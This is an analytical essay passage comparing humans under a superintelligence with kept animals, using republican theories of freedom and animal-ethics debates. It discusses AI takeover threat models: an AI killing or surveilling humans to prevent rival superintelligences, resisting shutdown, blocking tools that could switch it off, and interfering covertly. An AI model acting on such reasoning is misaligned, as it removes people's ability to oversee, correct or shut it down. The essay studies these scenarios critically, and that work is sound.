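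*If you're not supposed to end up as a pet*, another LessWrong post, asks why human values should rule out being an AI's pet at all. The post assumes that people can build AIs that care enough to keep humans as pets but cannot make them care more. It argues that evolution had no chance to give humans an aversion to being an AI's pet, so the objection would have to come from how people feel about living under much more powerful humans. This seems too quick, since people can reasonably dislike a new situation for resembling an old one they had good reason to hate.

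Parfit's point shows that a changed person may have no complaint of their own, but the change may still have been a bad idea. Someone choosing between two possible populations can still ask which would have better lives. A change made for a being's benefit would still help it if the keeper disappeared. Freedom from genetic disease would still help, but a French bulldog's face would not, and neither would an inability to feel lonely if it left people unable to notice that they needed each other.

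It also matters whether people choose such changes for themselves. A person with crippling loneliness might choose to have it reduced, knowing what it felt like and what life might be like without it, but people born without it couldn't make that comparison. *Are we the Wolves now?* asks whether an AI would let "a few wolf packs" of unaltered humans survive in the wild. Those humans would be useful to everyone else, since biologists have learned much of what they know about how dogs changed by comparing them with surviving wolves.

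## Whether a well-kept animal or person is free

A dog can be content while its owner decides when it goes out, whether it has puppies and, in the end, when it dies. Its contentment does not settle whether it is free, because philosophers define freedom in different ways. Under what Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, a being is free as long as nobody interferes with it, so a dog with an easygoing owner may be fairly free. On the republican account (named after self-governing republics, not the American party), a being is unfree if someone else could interfere with it at will, even if they never do. Republicans call this condition domination, and it applies to every pet.

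### Sparrow's argument against becoming pets

The philosopher Philip Pettit is the leading modern defender of the republican account. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) repeats his example of a horse whose rider leaves the reins loose. The horse goes where it likes, but only because the rider lets it.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied Pettit's theory to the line about pets credited to Minsky. Many people who worry about superintelligence ask how to make it friendly. Sparrow argues that even a friendly one would leave people unfree:

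1. In Pettit's definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.
2. A superintelligence would have the capacity to interfere in almost any human choice.
3. Interference is arbitrary if the interferer can choose it at pleasure, without having to follow the interests of the people affected as they themselves judge them.
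4. A kind ruler who interferes only for people's good still decides what their good is, and whether to go on being kind. Kindness therefore does not make the power any less arbitrary.
5. Effective challenge would. A democratic government can make people pay tax without dominating them, because it has to justify the tax and citizens can block it. As a last resort, they can overthrow the government.
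6. Humans could not overthrow a superintelligence, so even a friendly one would dominate them.

Sparrow says that power must be "hostage to reason" if people are to be free, meaning that rulers must listen to arguments and be unable to go ahead when their own arguments fail to convince. An AI that patiently consulted everyone on Earth would listen to arguments, but nobody could stop it from going ahead if it failed to convince them.

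Pettit's definition says "to the extent that", so domination comes in degrees. *Digital Domination* (2025), which argues for republican liberty in AI, quotes an earlier version in which the dominator can interfere "with impunity and at will". On that wording, a law can reduce domination without ending it. Since 2007, owners in England and Wales have been legally required to give their animals suitable housing, enough food and protection from pain, as Cochrane (2009) explains in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?* An owner there can no longer starve a dog with impunity, but still decides almost everything else about its life.

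Pettit also offers a rough test for domination, the "eyeball test". In a free society, people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, even if one is much richer. Sparrow thinks humans would fail this test with a superintelligence. They would know they survived only because it let them, so they would try to please it, much as pets please their owners to get fed. They would also find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

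The eyeball test is the weaker part of Sparrow's case because it assumes that people sense their own position accurately. People who had come to like AI rule through adaptive preference might look into its cameras calmly, even though, according to the rest of Sparrow's argument, they would still be dominated.

### Affection as a form of power

Sparrow argues that an owner's affection does not make a pet free. The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan went further in *Dominance and Affection: The Making of Pets* (1984), arguing that affection can itself be a form of power. He holds that dominance produces a victim when it lacks affection and a pet when it is combined with affection. His examples include trees that gardeners stunt to fit in pots, goldfish bred to have bulging eyes, and dwarfs kept as favourites at European courts. In each case, people reshaped or confined a living thing because they delighted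 in it.

Tuan's examples illustrate his claim but cannot prove it, since he chose cases that fit. Parents love their children and have great power over them, but most want them to grow up and leave home. Still, Tuan identifies a danger that people could easily miss if they worried only about whether an AI will care. Someone indifferent to dogs would have had no reason to breed flat-faced ones. An AI charmed by humans could have more reason to interfere with them than one that respected them from a distance.

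### An AI that could not turn against people

One reply to Sparrow is that a superintelligence could be built so that it cannot act on a whim. If engineers built one that reliably served human interests, it would have to use its power in line with those interests, so its power would not be arbitrary by Pettit's definition.

Sparrow considers this reply and distinguishes an AI that will never want to harm people from one that cannot. If it merely never wants to, people still depend on what it wants. Only an AI that could not act against human interests would leave people free, and he doubts that anyone could build one. He also fears that an AI with a fixed idea of human interests might have the wrong one, and he questions whether a machine with such limits on its desires would be an agent at all.

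Doubting that the machine is an agent does not help him. Luck points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. If the machine were not an agent, it could not dominate anyone in the republican sense, because domination is a relation between agents. The people who designed it might still dominate others through it.

Republican philosophers disagree about what makes power arbitrary. According to Allen and von Essen, in *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination*, Pettit requires that officials follow people's interests and that people can challenge them. Frank Lovett and Christian List drop the second requirement, as long as a neutral third party enforces the rules. By their standard, an AI reliably bound by such rules might not dominate anyone.

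The political theorist G. D. Blunt objects that Lovett and List's standard would excuse an idealised apartheid, in which conscientious officials gave unequal rights to supposedly inferior races and an impartial body enforced them. Most people would still call that domination. Even their standard requires someone who can enforce the rules against a superintelligence, and it is hard to see who that would be.

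Sparrow's test may also be too strict. He says that a friendly AI would dominate people because it could harm them if it wanted to. Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) argues that a large enough group of citizens could always band together against any one person, so by republican standards nobody can be free. Republicans can answer that scattered people who might band together are not yet an agent with power over anyone. This answer may work for ordinary societies, but it would not work for a superintelligence, which could act alone.

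### An AI that chose not to interfere

A superintelligence could also decide to leave people alone. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares this to living under the laws of physics. People obey those laws in every detail but don't think that physics coerces them. A superintelligence might likewise run the world while leaving people to make their own decisions and live with the consequences.

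The comparison with gravity fails for republicans because gravity has no will and cannot change its mind about anyone. An AI that held back would be more like the rider with loose reins, who can tighten them at any time. Its subjects would be free in the negative sense and have far more choice than most pets. The reply therefore answers people who mainly fear interference, but not those who object to living by someone else's permission.

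The AI would have to give up some of its power to satisfy republican theorists of freedom, for instance by letting people shut it down. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a legal right to shut it down would not be enough, and that engineers would have to guarantee technically that people could do so. Whether engineers could guarantee this for a system capable of resisting is an open problem.

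Rost sees the gap in ability itself as a further difficulty. Rost tests an imagined superintelligence with limited official powers against six requirements, including accountability and non-domination, and finds that it fails four. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by keeping the AI to its assigned tasks and preparing for breakdowns. The other two are that citizens could not understand the AI's reasons or control it, and Rost thinks these call for new political theory.

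People must be able to tell when a decision is arbitrary in order to challenge it. Few voters understand everything a central bank does, but legislators can judge its results, question its officials and change its powers. Rost argues that such checks would weaken together under a superintelligence, because they all rely on the same human ability to oversee it.

People can sometimes trust an authority they do not understand because of its track record, as patients trust surgeons. Rost replies that this works only if people can judge the results themselves. In some areas they could, since anyone would notice if malaria disappeared. It would be harder to tell whether people were happier because their lives had improved or because the AI had changed what they wanted.

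### Wanting a good ruler

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but denies that this must be bad. He applies Sparrow's argument to God. A perfectly good, all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone convinced by Sparrow should therefore want God not to exist. Some people would accept this. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God. But anyone who would welcome a perfectly good God has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

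Luck argues that people should want to be "optimally free" rather than completely free, with as much freedom as they can have under a ruler who interferes only when that is right. He imagines a future in which advanced technology has corrupted humanity, and people set out to protect their luxuries by destroying every alien civilisation that might build a rival superintelligence. An AI that could never act against human interests would let this happen. Luck prefers an AI that dominates humanity and could stop it.

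He supports this with the work of the philosopher Anca Gheaus. She argues that children should live with as little domination as possible rather than none, because removing every power that parents could misuse would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need.

Luck shows that domination can be better than some alternatives, but his examples support less control than pets live under. In the alien example, the AI steps in to protect others, which does not justify overriding people for their own good. Parents have power over small children because the children cannot yet run their own lives. Luck notes that someone could argue humanity is just as immature, but he does not argue this himself. Believers usually take goodness to be part of God's nature, whereas people would have to find out whether an AI was good. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right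 kind of ruler.

### Better a pet than dead

The LessWrong post that asked why human values should rule out being an AI's pet replies more bluntly that a happy pet is better off than a dead person. It adds that nearly everyone starts life in the care of parents far more powerful than they are, and that many adults who depend on others have worthwhile lives.

Sparrow could agree with most of this. He allows that people might sometimes do well to accept becoming an AI's pets, but calls the prospect a threat rather than a promise. Someone who sensibly hands over a wallet at gunpoint has still been robbed. Likewise, preferring life as a pet to extinction does not show that pets are free.

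The sources disagree mainly about what to do before a superintelligence exists. Luck explains why this matters by comparing AI to a flight. People board planes despite the risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely, but few would board if the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived. Sparrow thinks the loss of freedom is itself a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. The LessWrong post treats such a halt as sensible if it would lead to AIs that care more about people, and foolish if it would raise the risk of extinction. It would base the choice on the wish to survive rather than on feelings about being a pet.

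### Do animals want freedom or only good lives?

Cochrane, a British political theorist, argues that even if domination is bad for people, it is not bad for most animals. He starts by asking why people value freedom. Truman Burbank, the hero of the film *The Truman Show*, has good friends and a loving wife, but he does not know that they are actors and that his whole life is a television programme. Most people think he would be better off knowing, even if the truth made him less happy.

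Cochrane's explanation is that most humans are autonomous, meaning they can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. Truman cannot do this while a television producer arranges his choices. Cats, rats and frogs have desires but show little sign that they can reflect on them and choose different goals.

The same restriction can harm a person but not an animal. Cochrane compares a well-treated pet dog with a slave who has a kind master. The dog can still seek food, company and exercise, but the slave cannot choose and lead her own life. Breeding and raising a person solely to be a gymnast would also harm them, but training a horse for show-jumping need not harm the horse, as long as it does not suffer.

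Cochrane does not defend most of what people do to animals. A hen in a cramped cage has a strong interest in getting out, because the cage makes it suffer. He would ban keeping great apes, whales and dolphins as a precaution, because they may be autonomous. But he thinks most animal keeping should be reformed to end the suffering, not abolished.

He also rejects the claim that animals are always better off living as they would in nature. Stags naturally fight for mates, but a fight is not good for a stag that loses and suffers a painful wound.

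Giroux (2016) argues in *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* that Cochrane relies on the wrong conception of liberty, the positive one, which is about governing one's own life. She holds that negative and republican liberty require less of a being, and that any being capable of agency has an interest in them that a right should protect. This fits the case of a cat crying at a closed door. The cat has no plan for its life, but it wants to go out and someone is stopping it.

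Her argument is less convincing for domination on its own. If the door is always open, the owner's unused power to shut it makes no difference the cat could notice. Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, asks why animals should care about a power that nobody uses. The power still puts them at risk, because owners fall ill, move house or lose interest, and some pets end up in shelters. But this makes freedom from domination valuable as a means to safety, which is close to Cochrane's view.

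Schmidt argues that freedom can matter a great deal even if it is only a means. Cochrane assumes that a keeper who knows what freedom is good for can supply those things directly. Schmidt replies that often nobody knows in advance what those things will be. A person who loves teaching is still better off with other careers open, because tastes change, and psychologists have found that people underestimate how much their own tastes will change. Animals change too, and they cannot explain what they want. Keepers who offer a bear several enclosures may learn that it likes one they would never have picked.

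Ignorance is one of the five reasons for control, but Schmidt argues that it is a reason for freedom. It can be both for the same animal. An owner who does not yet know whether she can trust her rescued dog off the lead has a reason to keep it on. She also does not know which path it would enjoy, so she has a good reason to let it choose the way.

### Why people need freedom even if dogs do not

Sparrow says that the pets of kind owners are still pets, but his case does not depend on owners wronging their pets. If Cochrane is right, a well-kept dog loses little or nothing by being dominated, while a person in the same position would lose the chance to direct her own life, which most animals are unable to do anyway. Living under a kind master might therefore be good for dogs and bad for people.

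This weakens the comfort that Wozniak drew from his dog, because even if every pet dog were thriving, that would be poor evidence that people could thrive as pets. It also means someone can oppose AI rule and keep a dog without contradiction.

On Cochrane's account, people have an interest in freedom because they can form and revise a plan of life. They would not lose that ability if a superintelligence existed, even if human plans looked as simple to it as chasing a ball looks to people. But an AI need not accept Cochrane's account. It might decide that only beings with some further ability, which humans lack, have a real interest in running their own lives, much as people have drawn the line just below themselves.

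### Zoopolis

In *Zoopolis: A Political Theory of Animal Rights* (2011), Donaldson and Kymlicka propose an alternative to Francione's plan to stop breeding domesticated animals. They agree with Francione that people should not own animals and that animals have basic rights, such as the right not to be killed. But they think people also owe animals different things depending on their relationship, just as a country has different duties to its citizens, its neighbours and its foreign residents.

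| Animals | Status | What people owe them |
|---|---|---|
| Domesticated animals, such as dogs and cattle | Citizens of a shared community | Care, medical treatment and a say in decisions that affect them |
| Wild animals in their own habitats | Members of sovereign communities | Leaving their territory alone, with help in some emergencies |
| Wild animals living among people, such as crows and raccoons | Denizens, or residents without full citizenship | Secure residence, with fewer duties on either side |

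Many people with severe intellectual disabilities cannot debate laws, but they are citizens, and others who know them well can work out what they want and speak up for them. Donaldson and Kymlicka do not expect dogs to vote, but they think people can do the same for animals by watching what the animals choose, avoid and enjoy.

This is also their answer to Francione. They argue that dependence is not degrading in itself, because everyone depends on others at some time, and that what matters is how the stronger party responds. They add that breeding a group out of existence is a strange way to make up for having wronged it. When the United States abolished slavery, justice required making the freed people equal citizens, though their ancestors had been brought there by force.

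The book argues that domesticated animals, as citizens, would have a right against unnecessary limits on their sexual and reproductive lives, and a right to have their offspring looked after. It allows some limits, so a community that could not care for more kittens might still neuter cats. This is awkward for the theory, because a community that limited breeding too strictly would eventually have no domesticated animals, which is the outcome Francione wants.

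Sovereignty would rule out much wildlife management, such as shooting elephants simply to keep a park's population at 7,000. Its implications are less clear for the fenced herds of the Oostvaardersplassen, which had little independence to respect.

### Objections to animal citizenship

Grandjean (2014), in *Political Animals?*, objects to animal citizenship because citizens are responsible for what they do, whereas animals are innocent and cannot be held responsible. The comparison with disabled people partly meets this objection, since most people would not take citizenship away from someone who could not be held responsible. But the comparison shows only that some people can be citizens without being responsible for their actions. A community in which a whole class of members could never be responsible would differ greatly from any existing state.

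Other critics object to sorting animals by group. A hungry stray dog and a hungry fox may suffer equally, yet under such sorting the dog has a claim to be fed and the fox may not. Cochrane wants rights that do not depend on group membership. Martha Nussbaum, in *Response to Alasdair Cochrane*, also rejects excluding wild animals from citizenship and suggests that all sentient animals are roughly citizens of the world. The philosopher Oscar Horta has argued that sovereignty would leave wild animals to terrible suffering, since most die young.

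In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013) replied that belonging to a particular community matters morally for animals as well as people. A good answer to Horta would have to show that people could reduce suffering in the wild without causing more, and the record of Kruger and the Oostvaardersplassen makes that doubtful. This doubt is a practical reason for restraint, but it would weaken if people became much better at managing nature.

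The debate has moved on to how animals could take part in politics. Donaldson and Kymlicka discussed their latest book on the subject in The Animal Turn's *Animals and the Right to Politics with Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka* (2026). Cochrane responded to their more recent work in *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy* (2026).

### Speaking for others

The political theorist Marcel Wissenburg raises the most serious objection for anyone applying Zoopolis to humans. He says animals can have rights but cannot claim them or challenge the people who assign them. He thinks the arrangement, however kind, resembles feudalism more than a republic, with humans at the top giving every creature its place.

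Allen and von Essen reply that others, such as animal charities, can contest the rules on animals' behalf. The animals would not have elected these representatives, but Allen and von Essen think this can be enough when the beings concerned really cannot act for themselves and their representatives have to defend their claims in public.

They test this idea against an imagined version of apartheid in which only white people may challenge the laws on behalf of black people. The white representatives sincerely believe they are serving black people's interests. The system still dominates black people, because they are capable of representing themselves but are not allowed to.

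Humans under a superintelligence would be in the position of the black citizens in this example. An AI representative might understand their interests better than they did, but they could still speak for themselves. A republican could therefore accept representatives for dogs and reject them for people.

Sovereignty would give humans their own territory and laws, which might suit them better, but it would not by itself free them from domination. A country that keeps its independence only because a stronger neighbour has chosen not to invade is still dominated. Wild gorillas would be in that position if governments adopted the proposals in *Zoopolis*, because humans would write the treaty and could revoke it.

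## Whether a more capable keeper would need the same controls

People who manage animals have limited land, money and understanding, and a superintelligence would have far more of all three. If those limits are the main reason keepers restrict animals, a keeper without them might leave humans largely alone, even if it kept the power to intervene.

### Six controls and five reasons

The table shows why people use each of the main controls. A dash means that the reason plays little or no part.

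| Control | Scarcity | Ignorance | Danger to others | Protection of the animal | Taste or convenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fences | Farms and towns surround the wild land that is left. | Managers cannot tell which elephant will raid a field. | Lions kill cattle, and elephants trample crops. | A clear boundary keeps settlers out. | – |
| Dehorning | Reserves cannot afford enough guards. | – | Fewer raids should mean fewer gunfights. | Poachers have less reason to kill the rhino. | – |
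| Culling | The land cannot feed every animal. | Managers misjudge how many animals the land can hold. | One species may wipe out another. | Rangers shoot starving animals to spare them. | Waterholes dug for tourists made Kruger's damage worse. |
| Captive breeding | Zoos have few places, and safe habitat is rare. | – | – | Hunters or poisons kill the free animals. | Visitors pay to see large, popular species. |
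| Neutering | There are too few homes. | Owners cannot ask a dog whether it wants puppies. | Street dogs bite people and spread rabies. | Intact females risk womb infections. | Owners dislike roaming and marking. |
| Breeding for looks | – | – | – | – | Owners find flat faces appealing. |

Scarcity is part of the reason for every control except breeding for looks, and ignorance is part of the reason for half of them. Both should shrink as a keeper's resources and knowledge grow. According to the argument from abundance, a keeper with plenty of everything would therefore have little reason to use most of the controls people use on animals. If elephants had enough land, Kruger would never have had surplus elephants to cull. If wild populations were large and safe, zoos would not need studbooks.

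Scarcity also explains some of the controls in the other columns. Vets dehorn a rhino to protect it, but it needs protection only because the reserve cannot stop every poacher. A family keeps its cat indoors because of a nearby road that the family cannot move. Large animals are hard to conserve because they need a lot of space, some endanger people and livestock, and guarding them from poachers is expensive (Lindsey, Chapron and colleagues, 2017, *Relative efforts of countries to conserve world’s megafauna*). More land and money would solve most of these problems and also reduce the danger, because lions with enough room and prey would meet fewer cattle.

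Breeding for looks is different because it comes from the keeper's taste, which wealth does not remove and usually makes easier to satisfy. If a superintelligence preferred humans with a particular look or temperament, only its own values would keep it from breeding them for those traits.

### How much a rich keeper would spend

A keeper's wealth helps only those the keeper spends it on. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* and *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) both expect the cost of keeping humans well to be negligible for a sufficiently advanced AI.

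Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts rough numbers on this. It estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. The delay would cost well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Even so, a keeper could choose among cheaper and dearer ways of sparing people:

- Leaving the Earth in good condition would cost the most, though probably still less than a billionth of those resources.
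- Keeping people alive in their own bodies would cost less. An AI could boil the oceans, destroy the rest of nature and house humanity in a shelter.
- Keeping people only as uploads, meaning computer emulations of their brains, might cost about a trillionth.

An AI with only slight concern for humans might choose the shelter. Space inside would be scarce however much the AI owned, so the inhabitants might face limits on where they lived and how many children they had. Similarly, many of Africa's fenced reserves lack the money to maintain their fences, though the sums would be tiny for any government. The animals' conditions depend on the budget people give the reserves, and the wealth of the outside world makes little difference.

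### What wealth and knowledge have done so far

If the argument from abundance is right, richer and better-informed societies should control animals less. Frank (2008), in *Is there an "animal welfare Kuznets curve"?*, proposed a similar hypothesis, that harm to animals first rises and then falls as an economy grows, as the economist Simon Kuznets had suggested inequality does.

Faunalytics' *Improved Animal Welfare Is Related To Income Equality* describes research that found little evidence for Frank's curve, except possibly in the treatment of pets. Experiments on animals increased in high-income European countries, though experiments on cats and dogs showed some evidence of levelling off in the richest. Equality seemed to matter more than income, since the more equal rich countries ate less meat and had stricter rules protecting animals. Meat eating may begin to fall at very high incomes,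 but few countries have reached them.

*Determinants of Animal Protection Policy* compared how strictly countries protect animals and also found no significant effect of income. Countries with stronger democratic institutions and more animal protection groups tended to have stricter policies. Neither result proves a cause, but both suggest that wealth alone does not make keepers kinder and that animals do better where someone can put pressure on the people in charge.

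Some poorer countries have also been more willing than rich ones to live beside large animals. Lindsey and colleagues scored 152 countries on their large mammals, the protection of those animals' habitat and the share of national income spent on conservation. Botswana came first, followed by Namibia, Tanzania, Bhutan and Zimbabwe. Countries with above-average scores had a mean income of $15,587 per person, compared with $24,146 for the others. The richest countries did give a disproportionately large share of their income to conservation, so in effect many of them pay for wildlife while poorer countries share land with it. The index partly reflects history, because a country that killed off most of its large animals long ago scores badly even if its people now care about wildlife.

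These studies measure harm and protection, and a keeper can protect an animal well while controlling it closely. Individual cases say more about control, and they point both ways. Some keepers loosened their hold as they learned more:

- Kruger stopped its mass culls and later closed most of its artificial waterholes.
- Many zoos have given elephants bigger enclosures and more natural herds.
- Several rich countries have banned declawing, and Norway restricts neutering.

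In other cases, money and knowledge brought more control. Fenced lion reserves spent far more per square kilometre than unfenced ones, and DNA tests now help managers choose lions' mates. American shelters kill far fewer dogs than in the 1970s, but hardly any dogs now roam and most are neutered. Street dogs in West Bengal have much more freedom, but most die as pups.

These cases suggest that keepers kill less and supervise more as they become more capable. Condors fly free, but staff regularly catch them to test their blood. Greater capability may not be the only explanation, because traffic also grew in rich countries and gave owners a new reason to keep dogs off the streets. No society has come close to the abundance that a superintelligence might have, so we cannot rule out from history that control falls away at that level. But these cases do show that a keeper can gain resources, knowledge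 and concern for an animal's welfare and still manage its life more closely than before.

### Humans can build rivals

Danger to others could be a stronger reason to control humans than to control gorillas. People can protect gorillas without worrying that they will invent something that threatens humanity. But humans have already built powerful AI, and in this scenario they, or AIs they made, have built a superintelligence.

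Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that even an AI indifferent to humans would have reasons to destroy them. People who had built one superintelligence could build another "if left unchecked", and the second might be a real threat to the first. Soares expects that killing everyone would be easier than watching them all, especially since people would try to evade the surveillance.

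A caring AI would not kill humans to remove the risk from what they build, so it would have to either tolerate that risk or check what they build. Soares's reasoning would then lead to supervision instead of extermination.

People could also threaten one another with weapons, in which case the AI would be protecting some humans from others. This is central to Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AI Nanny". Goertzel, an AI researcher, imagined a machine somewhat cleverer than humans that would guard the world while people worked out how to build a superintelligence safely. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, rests the case on five premises:

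1. Nobody can practicably stop technology from advancing.
2. As it advances, individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with less money and skill.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor dangerous technology and prevent disasters.
4. A nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably produces a good future.
5. Permanent or very long limits on new technology are undesirable.

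The nanny in Goertzel's plan would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of food, water and housing. It would also have access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, and would block technologies that threatened its goals. The plan therefore includes both abundance and control. Abundance does not remove the second premise, because a person with plenty of food and a free house can still want to start a plague.

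Goertzel admits that he hates bosses and anything else that restricts freedom, and he defends the nanny as he defends government, as offensive but necessary. The fourth premise is the weakest part of his argument, because a machine strong enough to police the world would be very dangerous if its makers got its goals even slightly wrong.

Under a more recent plan, AIs would also restrain people. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China slow AI development and spend years making AI trustworthy. In about 2040 they give AIs control of the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes nuclear weapons. Human leaders keep the "policy layer", meaning day-to-day decisions. If a leader tried to launch the missiles for no reason, the AI would refuse. The planners assume that the AIs will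 share human values by then, and they worry about humans behaving badly.

Keepers restrict animals that endanger others. Owners muzzle dogs that bite, and officials shoot barred owls to save spotted owls. The danger in these cases comes from teeth, claws or appetite, and keepers can control it by physical means such as a fence or muzzle. No keeper has had to forbid an animal to learn or invent something. A limit on human technology could apply to laboratories, universities and private computers, so it might restrict what people think about as well as what they do.

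### A ban on building advanced AI

Suppose that a caring superintelligence forbids humans to build any AI more advanced than those they already have. Its reasons might be the same five that apply to animals:

- **Scarcity** supports the ban only weakly. A superintelligence could supply all the computer chips and electricity that human researchers might want.
- **Ignorance** supports it more strongly. The AI might understand people well and still not know what a newly built mind would want. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that the first AIs as capable as humans might themselves press for a pause, because they would not know how to make a superintelligence safe for anyone.
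- **Danger to others** is the best reason. A hostile superintelligence could harm billions of people who had no part in building it.
- **Protection of the builders** adds little, because the danger would extend far beyond them. If an experiment could hurt only the people who ran it, a ban would be paternalism and would need a different defence.
- **Convenience** also favours the ban, because a rival could end the AI's hold on power.

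The last reason deserves suspicion, because the same ban that protects humanity also protects the keeper's monopoly. Goertzel's nanny, for example, is instructed to block any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. That could include both a weapon of mass destruction and a tool for switching the nanny off.

One way to tell the reasons apart would be to see whether the AI let people build machines purely to check its work. An AI concerned only with danger should welcome such machines if they could not harm anyone, so an AI that banned even these would look more like it was protecting its own power. The test would be hard to apply, because a machine clever enough to audit a superintelligence might also be powerful enough to threaten people. Even a ban sincerely meant for safety could therefore take away people's best means of checking the AI's motives.

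Many people want to ban the development of superintelligence while humans still hold power. About 68,000 had signed a *Statement on Superintelligence* by late 2025, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026). The statement calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably. An AI's ban could therefore be similar to one that people want. But people would decide when to lift the ban in the statement, whereas only the superintelligence could lift its own.

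### Whether a lighter measure would do

A keeper who needs to contain a danger should use the mildest measure that works, just as muzzling a dog that bites is better than killing it. Researchers have designed measures milder than a complete ban, though these were meant for governments to impose on one another.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop dangerous advances in AI while leaving today's systems in use. The coalition would cap the number of calculations used in training, track AI chips to check compliance, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence.

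The AI Futures Project's plan would only delay superintelligence, until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Each country would move its chips into data centres that the other could inspect, and companies could keep building AI there, up to a limit on its abilities. The two governments would raise the limit together, then hold it for years at about the level of the best human experts.

The planners estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and they expect a country would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage with the rest. Nobody has tried this scheme, but the projections suggest that people could keep most uses of AI while inspectors watched the few places where someone could build a dangerous AI.

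A superintelligence could inspect data centres at least as well as rival governments could, so a capability ceiling seems better than a total ban. The ceiling would let people keep using and studying AI, and would mainly restrict the few organisations able to approach it.

This advantage could fade as chips and methods improve. Astral Codex Ten points out that dangerous AI might eventually need no more computing power than a university department has. Inspectors would then have to watch far more places, so a mild rule could become intrusive even if its wording stayed the same. Stopping chips and methods from improving altogether might take authoritarian measures.

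*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve possible futures in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, two of which involve lighter controls. In one of these, a "Gatekeeper" superintelligence interferes only as much as it must to prevent another superintelligence. It leaves nearly everything to people, unlike Tegmark's "Benevolent Dictator", which runs society under strict rules. But this one narrow prohibition blocks technological progress for ever and prevents anyone from building helper robots much beyond a slightly subhuman level.

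The AI in Tegmark's "Protector God" scenario interferes so discreetly that many people doubt it exists. People would feel freer under it than under inspectors, and a researcher whose experiments it caused to fail might never suspect why. But people can't appeal against interference they don't know about. If being able to challenge interference matters to freedom, as Pettit and Sparrow think, open inspection restricts freedom less, even if people notice it more.

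Goertzel would also require the nanny to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, and would give it a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. A time limit makes a ban easier to accept, though people living under it for two centuries would have only the machine's programming to rely on. The majority rule would help most when people agreed, but it would not protect a persecuted minority.

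### A keeper with nothing to fear

An overwhelmingly strong AI might not need any of these measures for its own safety. A critic commenting on Soares's essay argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. People do not police ants to stop them from building weapons. On this view, Soares's worry applies mainly to a weak AI, or to one still fighting for control, and a mature superintelligence could let people do as they liked.

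Redwood Research agrees that an AI's strength matters. It expects an AI that cares slightly about humans to spare them if doing so means giving up only a small amount of resources, but not if it needs to kill people to take or keep power. An AI whose power is secure should therefore be safer to live under than an insecure one. By the same reasoning, an AI might restrict people most early on, before it is sure of its position.

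*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives a different reason to expect restraint. It compares a very powerful AI to a rational autocrat, who avoids ruining his country because he hopes to keep profiting from it. Such an AI would have an "encompassing interest" in human welfare, and might limit its own powers so that people felt secure enough to invest.

The argument from mutual benefit fits badly with the argument from abundance. An autocrat restrains himself because he needs what his subjects produce, whereas a superintelligence with plenty of everything would need nothing that humans make. If it left people alone, it would be because it could spare the resources and wanted to. Mutual benefit might restrain a young AI and abundance a mature one, but neither argument offers reassurance about both periods.

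Leaving humans alone might take a superintelligence few resources, but so might controlling them. Another commenter on Soares's essay calculated that several superintelligent police officers for every human would need only slightly more resources than the humans' own food and energy. The commenter was explaining why an AI need not kill people, but the same calculation implies that it could supervise everyone. Kruger leaves most elephants unwatched partly because it cannot afford to watch them. A superintelligence would not face the scarcity that makes human keepers intrusive, but it would also lack this reason for restraint.

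The main weakness of the opposing case is that humans could still harm one another even if they couldn't harm the keeper. The young elephants at Pilanesberg killed rhinos while the park's managers remained safe, and the managers stepped in because they cared about the rhinos. An AI that nobody could hurt might likewise see one country about to destroy another. If it cared about people, it would have a strong reason to act, and so a reason for control that an indifferent AI would lack.

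A stronger keeper could still use narrower controls. Pilanesberg's managers dealt with the young male elephants by bringing in older bulls, which was gentler than shooting them. A superintelligence might protect victims directly, by curing an engineered disease within hours or disabling a missile after launch, and so have little need to forbid biology or rocketry. The better it was at undoing damage, the longer it could safely wait before intervening. But a rival superintelligence might be strong enough to stop it from undoing the damage, so a limit on building rivals would probably be among the last restrictions a caring AI gave up.

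## What humans can do that managed animals cannot

How much control a superintelligence would need also depends on the people it looks after. Elephants cannot tell a reserve manager where they are going or promise to stay out of the maize, but people can talk, make promises, and agree to things or refuse them. They know when they are being confined and can plan together to end it. They also build the AI and write most of what it learns from. Some of these abilities would make control less necessary, but others would only make it more painful for people or harder for the AI.

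### Why people do not trade with ants

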